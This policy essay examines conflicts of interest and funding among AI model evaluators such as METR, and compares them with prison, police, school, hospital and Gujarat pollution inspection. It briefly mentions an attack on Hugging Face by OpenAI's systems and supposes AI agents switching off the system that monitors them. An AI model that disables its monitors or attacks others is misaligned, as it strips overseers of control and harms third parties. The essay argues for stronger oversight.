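Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, reviews other studies that found no conclusive evidence of capture among regulators who move between government and industry, or even found that these regulators were more aggressive. One explanation is that regulators who want a good job in industry have to show skill, and winning hard cases is a good way to do so. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, object that people treat the revolving door as a single practice, and propose judging it by context.

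The context in AI isn't encouraging. A lawyer who beats a bank in court impresses other banks, because they can all see the result. But much of an embedded evaluator's work is confidential, so the developer's own staff are best placed to notice how good it is, and they will also remember whether the evaluator was pleasant to deal with.

### Job offers during an evaluation

METR disclosed in its report that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. But the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, only includes a question about whether anyone on the team works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, and METR could correctly answer no. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to argue that the standard is full of loopholes.

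He also points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman is right about the standard. Given the Australian findings, job talks are probably a bigger worry than a past job. METR's disclosure warns readers but doesn't fully deal with job talks, because readers can't tell whether the evaluator argued for a softer sentence in a meeting. American federal law makes it a crime for an official to work on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. An evaluator in the same position should leave the team until the talks are over.

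Stricter rules would make recruitment harder. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it has to compete with the developers for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. A researcher might never join an evaluator if leaving it meant staying out of the whole industry for two years. Under a narrower rule in American banking law, a senior examiner who has led the supervision of a bank can't take a job at that bank for a year after leaving the government. If METR's staff followed the same rule, someone who had assessed Anthropic could still go straight to OpenAI or Google.

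### Family and friends

Paul McDowell became chief inspector of probation in February 2014, while the government was handing over much of the probation service to private companies. His wife was a senior executive at one of the bidders, Sodexo. Later that year Sodexo and its partner Nacro, a charity McDowell had run, won six of the 21 regional contracts. He would have had to judge his wife's company in those six regions. He resigned in February 2015.

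Nobody showed that McDowell had favoured Sodexo. The inspectorate could have asked a deputy to handle the six regions, but a chief inspector also has to compare regions and say whether the whole reform is working. The conflict had also grown after his appointment, because nobody had known in advance who would win the contracts. An inspectorate therefore has to check for conflicts again whenever the services it inspects change owners.

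*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a similar case in AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. If nobody had discussed the appointment by then, the investigator could not have known about it while investigating, but the timing doesn't remove the conflict of interest for the next investigation of OpenAI.

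METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges considers this the most serious objection to METR as a check on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw altogether if it applied the same rule.

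AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluate models. This is true and explains the ties between evaluators and developers, but those ties can still do harm. Small professions can address this by having individuals withdraw from work where they have a conflict. METR could publish a list of which staff have withdrawn from work on which company, without naming anyone's partner. If it had nobody left to evaluate a particular developer's models, that developer would need a different assessor.

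A shared outlook is harder to record in a register of interests. Many people at METR and Anthropic believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and have read the same papers about why. This doesn't necessarily make METR lenient, and might make it more alarmed than an outsider would be. The more likely danger is that both organizations overlook the same problem. Hospital inspectors from different professions at least have a chance of noticing what their colleagues missed.

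### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors' independence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as the AI companies will under the White House accord.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, of which they randomly chose 233 for the new system. The other 240 carried on as before. For the chosen plants, they made these changes:

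1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a friendly one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors, so no money passed directly from the plant to its auditor.
3. The fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
4. A separate team went back to a random fifth of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutant at the same place.
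5. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those back-checks earned more.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when about 59% did. They tended to report readings just below the limit. Overall, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant complying.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report of this kind, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The same people used the same equipment at both, so the difference must have come from the incentives. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

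A simple inequality shows why the changes might work. An auditor who cares only about money gains by lying when

chance that honesty loses the client × value of the client > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth five years of fees to an auditor, and that an honest bad report carries a 40% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor two years of fees on average. If an auditor caught lying loses a business worth 20 years of fees, but the chance of getting caught is only 1%, lying costs an average of 0.2 years of fees. Random assignment reduces the cost of honesty to zero, because the client no longer chooses its auditor. Back-checks on a fifth of readings raise the chance of getting caught to 20%, and the cost of lying to four years of fees. With these numbers, either change alone would make honesty cost less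 than lying.

Each of the 233 plants got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks, or whether the central pool mattered once the fee was fixed. The extra pay for accuracy started later, but it was added to the other changes, so its effect alone is also unknown. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't rely on the 80% figure. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

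The result also shows the limits of a popular safeguard. Illinois will ban payments to AI auditors that depend on what the auditors find. But auditors in Gujarat had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because they wanted to be hired again the next year. AI auditors in Illinois will have the same incentive, because developers will still choose their auditors.

### Who pays the AI assessors

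In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It had announced its partnership with Accenture a month earlier, and will pay for that work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. She adds that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says neither exists yet.

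Accenture probably doesn't need Anthropic's money. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. The wider business relationship is more of a problem, because Accenture helps companies use AI, and a damning report on Claude could worry clients for whom it has just installed Claude.

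Other assessors disagree about whether to take money from the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from the employees of frontier developers. It is funded mainly by foundations and individuals, and METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research generally charges the market rate because it believes a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and removes staff who have a financial interest in them.

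METR's position is stronger, but it isn't fully independent of the companies either. It uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models. Gyges argues that tokens are equivalent to money and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

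The tokens are probably a smaller worry than access to unreleased models. With $71 million, METR could buy a lot of tokens, though perhaps not as many as it uses now, but only the developer can sell it that access. The funding chain is long, and the donors along it may not have asked for anything. Still, a foundation that gets its money from people with shares in Anthropic isn't an ideal source of funding for Anthropic's evaluator. METR's other donors make it easier for METR to do without that money.

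Investments can also give an assessor an interest in a competitor's success. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't rule out the work, as Bak-Coleman points out. He cites the rules that American heart specialists follow when they write medical guidelines. Under those rules, an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule would suit Goodfire fairly well. It could keep doing its main job, which is to help OpenAI's engineers find and fix problems, and leave any public verdict to others.

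Inspectors can stay independent even when the organisations they inspect pay for them. The Care Quality Commission gets most of its income from fees that hospitals and care homes have to pay, but a care home can't choose a different inspector or bargain over the fee after a bad report. A levy on frontier developers could work the same way, with a public body hiring and assigning the assessors.

Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where one competent engineer can measure a chimney's emissions about as well as another. An expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on deception, so the public body would have to draw teams separately for each kind of risk, perhaps from only two or three qualified ones. Back-checks would be easier, because a developer can keep the exact checkpoint that the first team tested, whereas a factory's smoke has blown away by the time the second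 team arrives.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Assessors who take no money from developers still depend on them for information. In a note to its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers know that four companies took part, but they can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. If the company with the worst results had withdrawn, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

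Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A prison inspector would also drop an allegation that the evidence didn't support. But relevance is a matter of opinion, and an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to judge embarrassing facts irrelevant. METR also tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies, whereas Ofsted generally encourages them between schools.

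The pilot's terms improved on some of METR's earlier agreements, which required it to submit its reports for approval. In the pilot, the companies got a draft a week before publication and could only comment. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. By November it had won the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

METR deserves credit for publishing all this, because outsiders could not have found out otherwise. The note describes an assessor that made concessions to keep its access, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that the companies had deliberately and repeatedly skewed its judgement. Based on what METR has published, one could allege "weak capture" at most, and even that would be hard to prove.

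### The critics and the assessors' reply

Gyges goes further and says that METR was never independent, so nobody could have captured it. Besides the friendships and the money, Gyges objects to METR's small size. It has about 35 employees, only a few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require independent audits and require action when the results are worrying. It says that such regulations don't exist and that work on evaluations draws effort away from passing them. If that is right, even an honest assessor could leave the public worse off by making a voluntary system look adequate.

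This argument has weakened. Illinois legislators have passed an audit requirement with hardly any opposition, and the existence of METR and Apollo Research probably helped, since a law can't require developers to hire a kind of expert that doesn't exist. But the White House accord partly supports the critics. Desai points out that it calls for independent auditors without defining what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies can say they have outside oversight while Congress is still deciding whether to require it.

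Assessors reply that keeping evaluators at a distance from developers also has drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with no friends or history in the industry, and no need of its goodwill, might be fully independent but see almost nothing.

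METR has also published criticism of Anthropic without losing access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. One example doesn't prove much, and Anthropic may have found the criticism easy to tolerate because it concerned the argument and not anyone's conduct.

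Gyges is right that METR wouldn't pass an accountant's independence test, but its work can still be useful. Readers should give most weight to findings that go against the developer's interests, and less to reassuring findings based on evidence they can't see.

### Supervisors inside the banks

Some of the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent work inside the largest American banks and spend years supervising a single one. Besides their legal right of access, they have two protections that METR lacks. The government pays their salaries, and the bank can't replace them with someone more lenient.

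Inspectors still get too close to the organisations they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its bank supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One employee told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

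Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists who broadcast extracts in 2014 found supervisors who were noticeably timid with the bank.

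Public bodies can also come to depend on fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks, was funded by the banks it supervised, and some lenders could choose between it and other supervisors. Its largest client, Washington Mutual, provided 12–15% of its income. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from a supervisor with a tougher reputation. Washington Mutual collapsed the following year, and Congress later abolished the office. A levy on AI developers would therefore protect assessors' independence only if developers couldn't choose their assessor. If several bodies could approve a model, each would have a reason to be lenient to attract developers.

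Bank supervisors now try to keep examiners from becoming attached to the banks they examine by rotating them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives each large bank a new lead examiner about every five years. An embedded AI evaluator would need to move sooner, because the company's models and methods change so quickly that much of what the evaluator knows will soon be out of date. Short stays, such as Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks, limit attachment but leave evaluators little time to learn which questions to ask. A stay of a year or two would be a reasonable compromise.

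## What happens after a bad report?

An inspector who can't give orders needs somebody else to act on a bad report. For prisons in England and Wales, this is the Justice Secretary, who has promised to respond publicly to the worst reports within 28 days. Other bodies have powers to intervene in police forces and state schools, and the CQC can act on its own findings. When an outside assessor finds something dangerous at an AI developer, usually only the developer is expected to respond.

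### The grant of 1856

The County and Borough Police Act 1856 gave the first police inspectors a good substitute for the power to give orders. The Treasury paid a quarter of a force's wage and uniform costs if an inspector certified the force as efficient. A town could ignore the inspector, but its ratepayers then had to pay the full cost. Parliament raised the grant to half in 1874, and by 1890 the inspectors were certifying every force. The grant was not the only reason, because an Act of 1888 had just abolished the police forces of the smallest boroughs.

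Withdrawing money works badly when the problem is a lack of money. In 1992 inspectors refused Derbyshire's police a certificate, partly because they thought the force lacked resources. Cutting its grant would have made the shortage worse.

### Urgent Notifications

After an ordinary inspection, the prison service has to draft an action plan to address the inspectors' concerns. HM Prison and Probation Service's *HMP Maidstone action plan* (2026), for example, came 25 days after the report. Since November 2017, the chief inspector has had a stronger option for the worst prisons, a public letter to the Justice Secretary called an Urgent Notification.

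HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Urgent Notifications and IRPs* sets out the procedure. Inspectors consider the prison's grades, whether it has failed before, how confident they are that it can improve and how vulnerable its prisoners are. The chief inspector writes to the minister within seven days of the inspection ending. The minister then has 28 days to explain publicly how the prison will improve, immediately and in the longer term.

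The criminal justice blogger Russell Webster explains that the failed Prisons and Courts Bill would have made this deadline law. The ministry instead agreed to it in a protocol, so a minister who missed it would be breaking a promise but not the law. According to the Ministry of Justice, the Justice Secretary accepted at the launch that he and his successors would be publicly accountable for the response.

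An Urgent Notification also comes out much sooner than a full report. The inspection of Pentonville ended on 10 July 2025, and the letter was public by 18 July. The report followed on 30 September.

The chief inspector issued four notifications in the year to March 2026, one of them jointly with other inspectorates. Ministers met the deadline every time, though three of the four replies came out on the last permitted day. The three adult prisons were:

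- **Pentonville, July 2025.** Taylor (2025), in *Urgent Notification*, invoked the process after inspectors found that the prison had illegally held many men beyond their release dates. Mahmood (2025), in *Urgent Notification*, replied for the government 22 days later. When inspectors returned in 2026, they found good progress on half the concerns they followed up, reasonable progress on a third and insufficient progress on the rest, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Pentonville*.
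- **Swaleside, December 2025.** The prison got the lowest grade on all four tests. It had not fully dealt with a single concern from its previous inspection in 2023, so two years of ordinary follow-up had achieved very little.
- **Woodhill, March 2026.** This was the prison's second notification in a row. It had received substantial support after the first and had still got worse. Lammy (2026), in *Urgent Notification*, called this disappointing, promised more help and said he would monitor the prison to make sure that "sustained progress is achieved this time".

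The fourth notification concerned Oakhill, a secure centre for children that had already had one. So the process is good at getting a minister's attention, but it doesn't guarantee that a prison will stay better once ministers turn to other matters.

The inspectorate doesn't supervise the action plan. It said in *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons welcomes new urgent notification agreement* (2017) that it lacked the capacity to monitor prisons continuously, and that this was the job of the prison service's managers. Instead, a small team goes back for two and a half days and usually checks no more than 15 concerns. To get the top mark, "good progress", a prison has to show a clear improvement for prisoners, not just a plan.

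Follow-up reviews have found widely varying progress. Inspectors found good progress on 11 of 14 concerns at Harmondsworth, an immigration removal centre whose earlier results were the worst of any such centre. Staff numbers had doubled, and much of the building had been refurbished. At Foston Hall, a women's prison, there was good or reasonable progress on all but one concern, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Reports published 26 January*. But HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Wormwood Scrubs* (2026) reports good or reasonable progress on only four of nine concerns and no meaningful progress on three. Inspectors choose places that worry them for these reviews, so the results don't show how prisons respond on average.

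### Police forces, schools and care homes

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, puts a force under closer monitoring, called "Engage", if the force isn't dealing with a serious problem. The force has to produce an improvement plan, and its chief constable reports on progress to a group that the chief inspector chairs. Greater Manchester Police entered Engage in December 2020, after inspectors estimated that it had failed to record about 80,000 crimes in a year. Its chief constable stood down that month, and the force left Engage in October 2022.

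Inspectors can't dismiss a chief constable, and in most areas only the elected police and crime commissioner can. In January 2026 the chief inspector criticised West Midlands Police over its case for banning Israeli football fans from a match. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable but had no power to sack him. He retired within days. A bad report can therefore end a chief constable's career even when the minister can't sack him, though this one might have stayed if he had been more stubborn.

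The consequences for schools have been more automatic. Under a 2016 law, the Education Secretary had to order any council-run school that Ofsted rated "inadequate" to become an academy, which usually meant an outside trust took it over. Labour ministers have since wanted more discretion, and send advisers to some weak schools before changing who runs them. An automatic penalty makes an inspector's grade hard to ignore, but it also adds to the pressure that did so much harm at Caversham Primary School.

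The CQC can act on a bad report itself. It can issue a warning notice, stop a care home from taking new residents, or suspend or cancel its registration. If people are at risk, it can impose restrictions immediately, but it needs a magistrate's order to cancel a registration urgently. The owner can appeal to a tribunal. These powers are more useful against a small care home than a big hospital. If the CQC closed the only emergency department in a city, patients would have nowhere to go. The hospital's managers know that, so a threat to restrict one service is more believable.

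### 13,300 recommendations

Inspectors often don't know whether anyone has followed their advice. The five home affairs and justice inspectorates made about 13,300 recommendations in the two years to March 2014, and 92% of them came from the prison inspectorate, according to the National Audit Office. The average report on a single prison or other place of detention made 65 recommendations. The number could overwhelm departments, and their audit committees weren't clear which recommendations took priority or who was tracking them.

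The prison inspectorate now makes far fewer demands. A governor can remember the 15 concerns at Isle of Wight much more easily than 65 recommendations. An AI assessor who finds 65 problems should probably also pick out the few that the company must fix before its next release.

Information about what happened after a report was poor in several areas. The Home Office sent the borders inspector irregular and very brief summaries, and the inspector didn't ask for more. Police and crime commissioners had to send the Home Secretary a formal response to each report on their force, but some responses contained little detail, and the Home Office didn't check their quality.

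The inspectorate of the Crown Prosecution Service did better. It had full access to the service's management information, tracked every recommendation and published follow-up reports. In 2013 it led a joint review of how the authorities dealt with hate crimes against disabled people. When it went back, it found that prosecutors still had a lot to do, and it told the service privately that it would publish a follow-up inspection. The service then revised its action plan, and its chief executive wrote to all staff about the importance of the work. The inspectors could say publicly that the service had ignored them, though they had no new power over it.

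An embedded AI evaluator could keep a similar list of findings, with the date the company fixed each one. The evaluator would need continuing access to company records, because a developer can report that it has repaired a monitoring system when it has only written a plan to repair it.

### Should inspectors have the power to enforce?

One argument for separating inspection from enforcement is that staff will be more candid. A nurse may tell an inspector about a mistake if the inspector can only write about it, but keep quiet if the inspector can close her ward. Separation also protects the inspector's judgement. A regulator that approved a hospital's recovery plan last year has a reason to conclude that the plan is working, because otherwise it has to criticise its own decision.

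The United States separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but can't enforce them. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could freely criticise the department's aviation regulator. The Transportation Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to the board's recommendations to the department, and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

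The argument for having one body both inspect and enforce is that polite advice is easy to ignore, as the two years at Swaleside show. Inspectors with no penalties behind them have to rely on embarrassment. A separate enforcer also has to read the report, check the evidence and decide what to do, while people may still be getting hurt. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) argues that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to penalties only if it fails, and that persuasion works better when everyone knows the penalties exist.

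Inspection and enforcement can be given to separate bodies. At Isle of Wight, prisoners could talk to inspectors who couldn't order anything, while the CQC dealt with breaches of the law. An AI inspectorate would do well to copy this arrangement. Engineers are more likely to talk to inspectors who can't fine their employer, and a court would scrutinise an opinion less than an order to withdraw a product. But there also has to be a regulator that is under some pressure to act on what the inspectors find.

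### Who has to act on a bad AI audit?

Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which other people have to understand and use. He adds that a company has less room to dispute its responsibility if it can't find fault with the audit's methods. But even a faultless audit needs a reader who has the power to act on its findings.

| Who gets the finding | What they learn | What they must do |
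|---|---|---|
| A board committee, under the White House accord | Reports from the auditor and the company's own teams | Make sure the company fixes problems, though nobody can enforce this |
| Customers | A summary or redacted report, if there is one | Nothing, but they can buy from someone else |
| Insurers | What they ask for before offering cover | Nothing, but they can charge more or refuse |
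| Illinois's attorney general, from 2028 | A redacted report | Nothing, but they can sue |
| The European Commission | The results of its own evaluation | Nothing, but it can order changes and fine the company |

Only the company's own board is expected to act on a bad report, and it must also consider the cost of delaying a product. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full, unredacted audit report to the board and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. If a board reads that its model is dangerous and does nothing, a regulator with only a redacted copy may never find out that the board knew.

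Customers and insurers could still have some influence. A bank that uses a model to write its software might switch after a bad security audit, but it would be less likely to leave over a risk that falls mainly on strangers, such as help with a biological weapon. Insurers care about harm to strangers if the developer might have to pay for it, but some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require frontier developers who sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks. Even then, no insurer could cover the whole cost of a catastrophe, so premiums would reflect only part of the danger.

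Illinois's penalties are small for companies of this size, but the European Commission has much stronger powers, which it can choose whether to use. Under Article 93 of the AI Act it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

### Promises to stop

The voluntary arrangements include little about stopping work after a bad report. Stan lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed with the White House, and none requires a company to pause training or delay a release if the auditor finds a serious problem. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism, within the limits of their agreements, but have no veto.

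Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had already made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, no outsider had the job of deciding who was right.

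Companies can also change these promises. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But an auditor can then find a company in full compliance with a standard it has just lowered. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this reason for lowering standards.

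### An Urgent Notification for AI

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's AI agents have been switching off the system that monitors them, and that managers have known for a month. A letter modelled on an Urgent Notification would go to the company's chief executive and a named public official, and would be published a day or so later. It could be as short as "The monitoring of internal agents does not work", which reveals no trade secrets, so the company would have much less reason to redact it than a full report. The evaluator would need a contract or a law that prevented the company from blocking the letter.

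Twenty-eight days would be too long to wait for the first reply, because a company could finish training a model and release it in that time. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and the same deadline would be reasonable for saying what they have stopped doing. A full plan could follow within 28 days, and the evaluators could check it a month or two later, much sooner than the eight months prison inspectors usually wait.

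A developer could take many steps short of closing, such as removing its agents' permission to change certain files, pausing one training run, or going back to an older model. It can usually withdraw a model in an afternoon and give its customers the previous version, whereas the Justice Secretary can't empty Woodhill that quickly. But a developer can't withdraw a model if anyone has been able to download the weights, so for those models the letter has to arrive before release.

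The harder problem is deciding who should answer a bad report on an AI developer. The Justice Secretary is responsible for Woodhill, can find money for it or replace its governor, and must answer questions about it in Parliament. Even a privately run prison works under contract to the ministry. A frontier developer belongs to its shareholders, and a minister who got a letter about it could truthfully reply that the government doesn't run the company. A British minister could add that most of these companies are American.

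A government could give itself a reason to respond to a bad report by making audits a condition of public contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. It would work much like the grant of 1856, since a developer could ignore the auditor but would lose the government's money. It would also have the weakness seen in Derbyshire, because an army that had come to rely on a model might be the customer least willing to give it up.

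The more direct solution is to name an official with the power to restrict a model, and require that official to reply in public. The European Union is closest to having this. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act sets no deadline for a public answer. Adding a deadline would be a small change to the law. The Commission could still decide that the scientists were wrong, as long as it explained why.

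## Does inspection improve what it inspects?

Inspection sometimes improves what it inspects, usually by a small amount. The best evidence comes from English schools, where pupils' test scores rose after their school failed an inspection. Hospital inspections have made staff follow procedures more closely, but it is unclear whether this helps patients. Few researchers have tested the effects of prison or police inspection, and there is little evidence that the first laws requiring audits of algorithms have made anyone better off.

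### Why it is hard to tell

Inspectors often visit a hospital because its figures were bad. Bad figures are partly due to bad luck, so they tend to improve the next year even if nobody visits, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Anyone who simply compared the figures before and after a visit would credit the inspectors with this improvement. Comparing inspected places with uninspected ones would be better, but most inspectorates eventually visit them all.

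Asking people whether inspection works doesn't settle the question either. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier search that found 56 articles on accreditation, in which outsiders check a hospital against set standards. Overall, the articles reported a positive effect, but the vast majority were surveys of what staff, patients and others believed. Only one study, a South African trial, was rigorous enough for the review.

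### Hospitals

The South African trial is also one of only two studies in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (2016), which covers research up to June 2015 and was published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. The trial randomly divided 20 public hospitals between an accreditation programme and a control group. Compliance with the standards that inspectors scored rose from 48% to 78% in the inspected hospitals and stayed at 43% in the others. But the median improvement on eight separate indicators of quality was only 2.4%. Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

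The other study in the Cochrane review tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in all of England's acute hospital trusts. Infections were already falling when inspections began, and the inspections did not speed up the fall. Two years later, the estimated effect was 70 more cases a quarter, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 250 fewer to 391 more, so the inspections could have either reduced infections or increased them.

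Norway has produced better evidence. In 2016 and 2017, six teams inspected the emergency departments of 24 hospitals to see how they dealt with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, put the teams in random order and gave each one eight weeks to visit four hospitals. In this stepped-wedge design, every hospital was eventually inspected, and those still waiting served as a comparison for those already inspected.

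The study used the records of 7,407 patients. After the inspections, the odds that a patient got antibiotics within an hour were 2.16 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.55). An increase of that size would raise the share of patients treated in time from, for example, 30% to about 48%. Five of the 11 measures of care improved significantly, including how soon a doctor saw the patient.

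Deaths within 30 days fell from 11.1% to 10.5%, but the study can't show that the inspections caused the fall. It was statistically significant after adjusting for how old and ill the patients were, but not after adjusting for the year as well. Only 1,433 patients arrived while some hospitals had been inspected and others had not, so the researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of inspection from that of time. The inspectors also collected the treatment data themselves and knew which records came from after their visit.

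*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) found no benefit from inspections by England's Care Quality Commission (CQC). It compared three groups of hospital trusts: 66 inspected by the large teams that the CQC introduced in 2013, 46 inspected under its older, cheaper system, and 38 not inspected that year. It measured safety by falls that hurt patients and by pressure ulcers (bedsores).

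Both problems had been getting rarer, but the improvement slowed after the inspections. In trusts inspected under the new system, the monthly decline in pressure ulcers shrank from 4.8 per 10,000 patients to 1.2. It also shrank in the uninspected trusts, from 7.7 to 2.4, so inspection probably didn't cause the slowdown, though it didn't prevent it either. The larger teams did no better than the smaller ones.

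This comparison is weaker than it looks because the CQC typically inspected the "uninspected" trusts within about five months of the study period. Hospitals also reported falls and ulcers themselves, and neither measure would show whether surgery or maternity care had become safer.

Norwegian inspectors may have achieved more than the CQC, which judged whole hospitals, because they examined one condition that doctors already cared about and went back to check patients' records 8 and 14 months later. Even so, the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Health trusts hold the key to effective and enduring change* (2019) reports that results were still unsatisfactory in just over 60% of the hospitals at 14 months, though most had made solid progress. AI assessors could copy the Norwegian method by choosing one thing to assess, such as whether the monitoring of internal agents works, and returning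 twice to measure it in the same way.

### What a failing grade does to a school

Studying schools is easier because pupils sit the same tests everywhere. *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015) used the timing of those tests, held in the second week of May, to study English primary schools that failed Ofsted inspections. A school that failed in the autumn had up to eight months to respond before the tests, while one that failed in June had already taken them. Both groups had failed, so comparing them largely avoids the problem of luck.

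*The School Inspector Calls*, Hussain's own account of the research in Education Next, reports that failing an inspection early raised pupils' scores by 0.12 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 to 0.09 in English. The maths gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Pupils who had started in the bottom quarter gained most, with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in maths.

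Schools could have produced these gains by drilling pupils for the test or keeping weak pupils out of it. Hussain found no sign that they had kept weak pupils out or concentrated on those near the pass mark. Three years later, at secondary school, the pupils were still 0.05 standard deviations ahead, so at least part of the gain was probably real learning.

Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, compared secondary schools that had only just failed inspection with schools that had only just passed. They assumed that the two groups were much alike and that an inspector could reasonably have passed or failed any of them. In their preferred sample of 314 schools, those that just failed had exam results 0.103 standard deviations higher after two years, or about one grade better in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. Unlike Hussain, they found little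 benefit for the weakest pupils.

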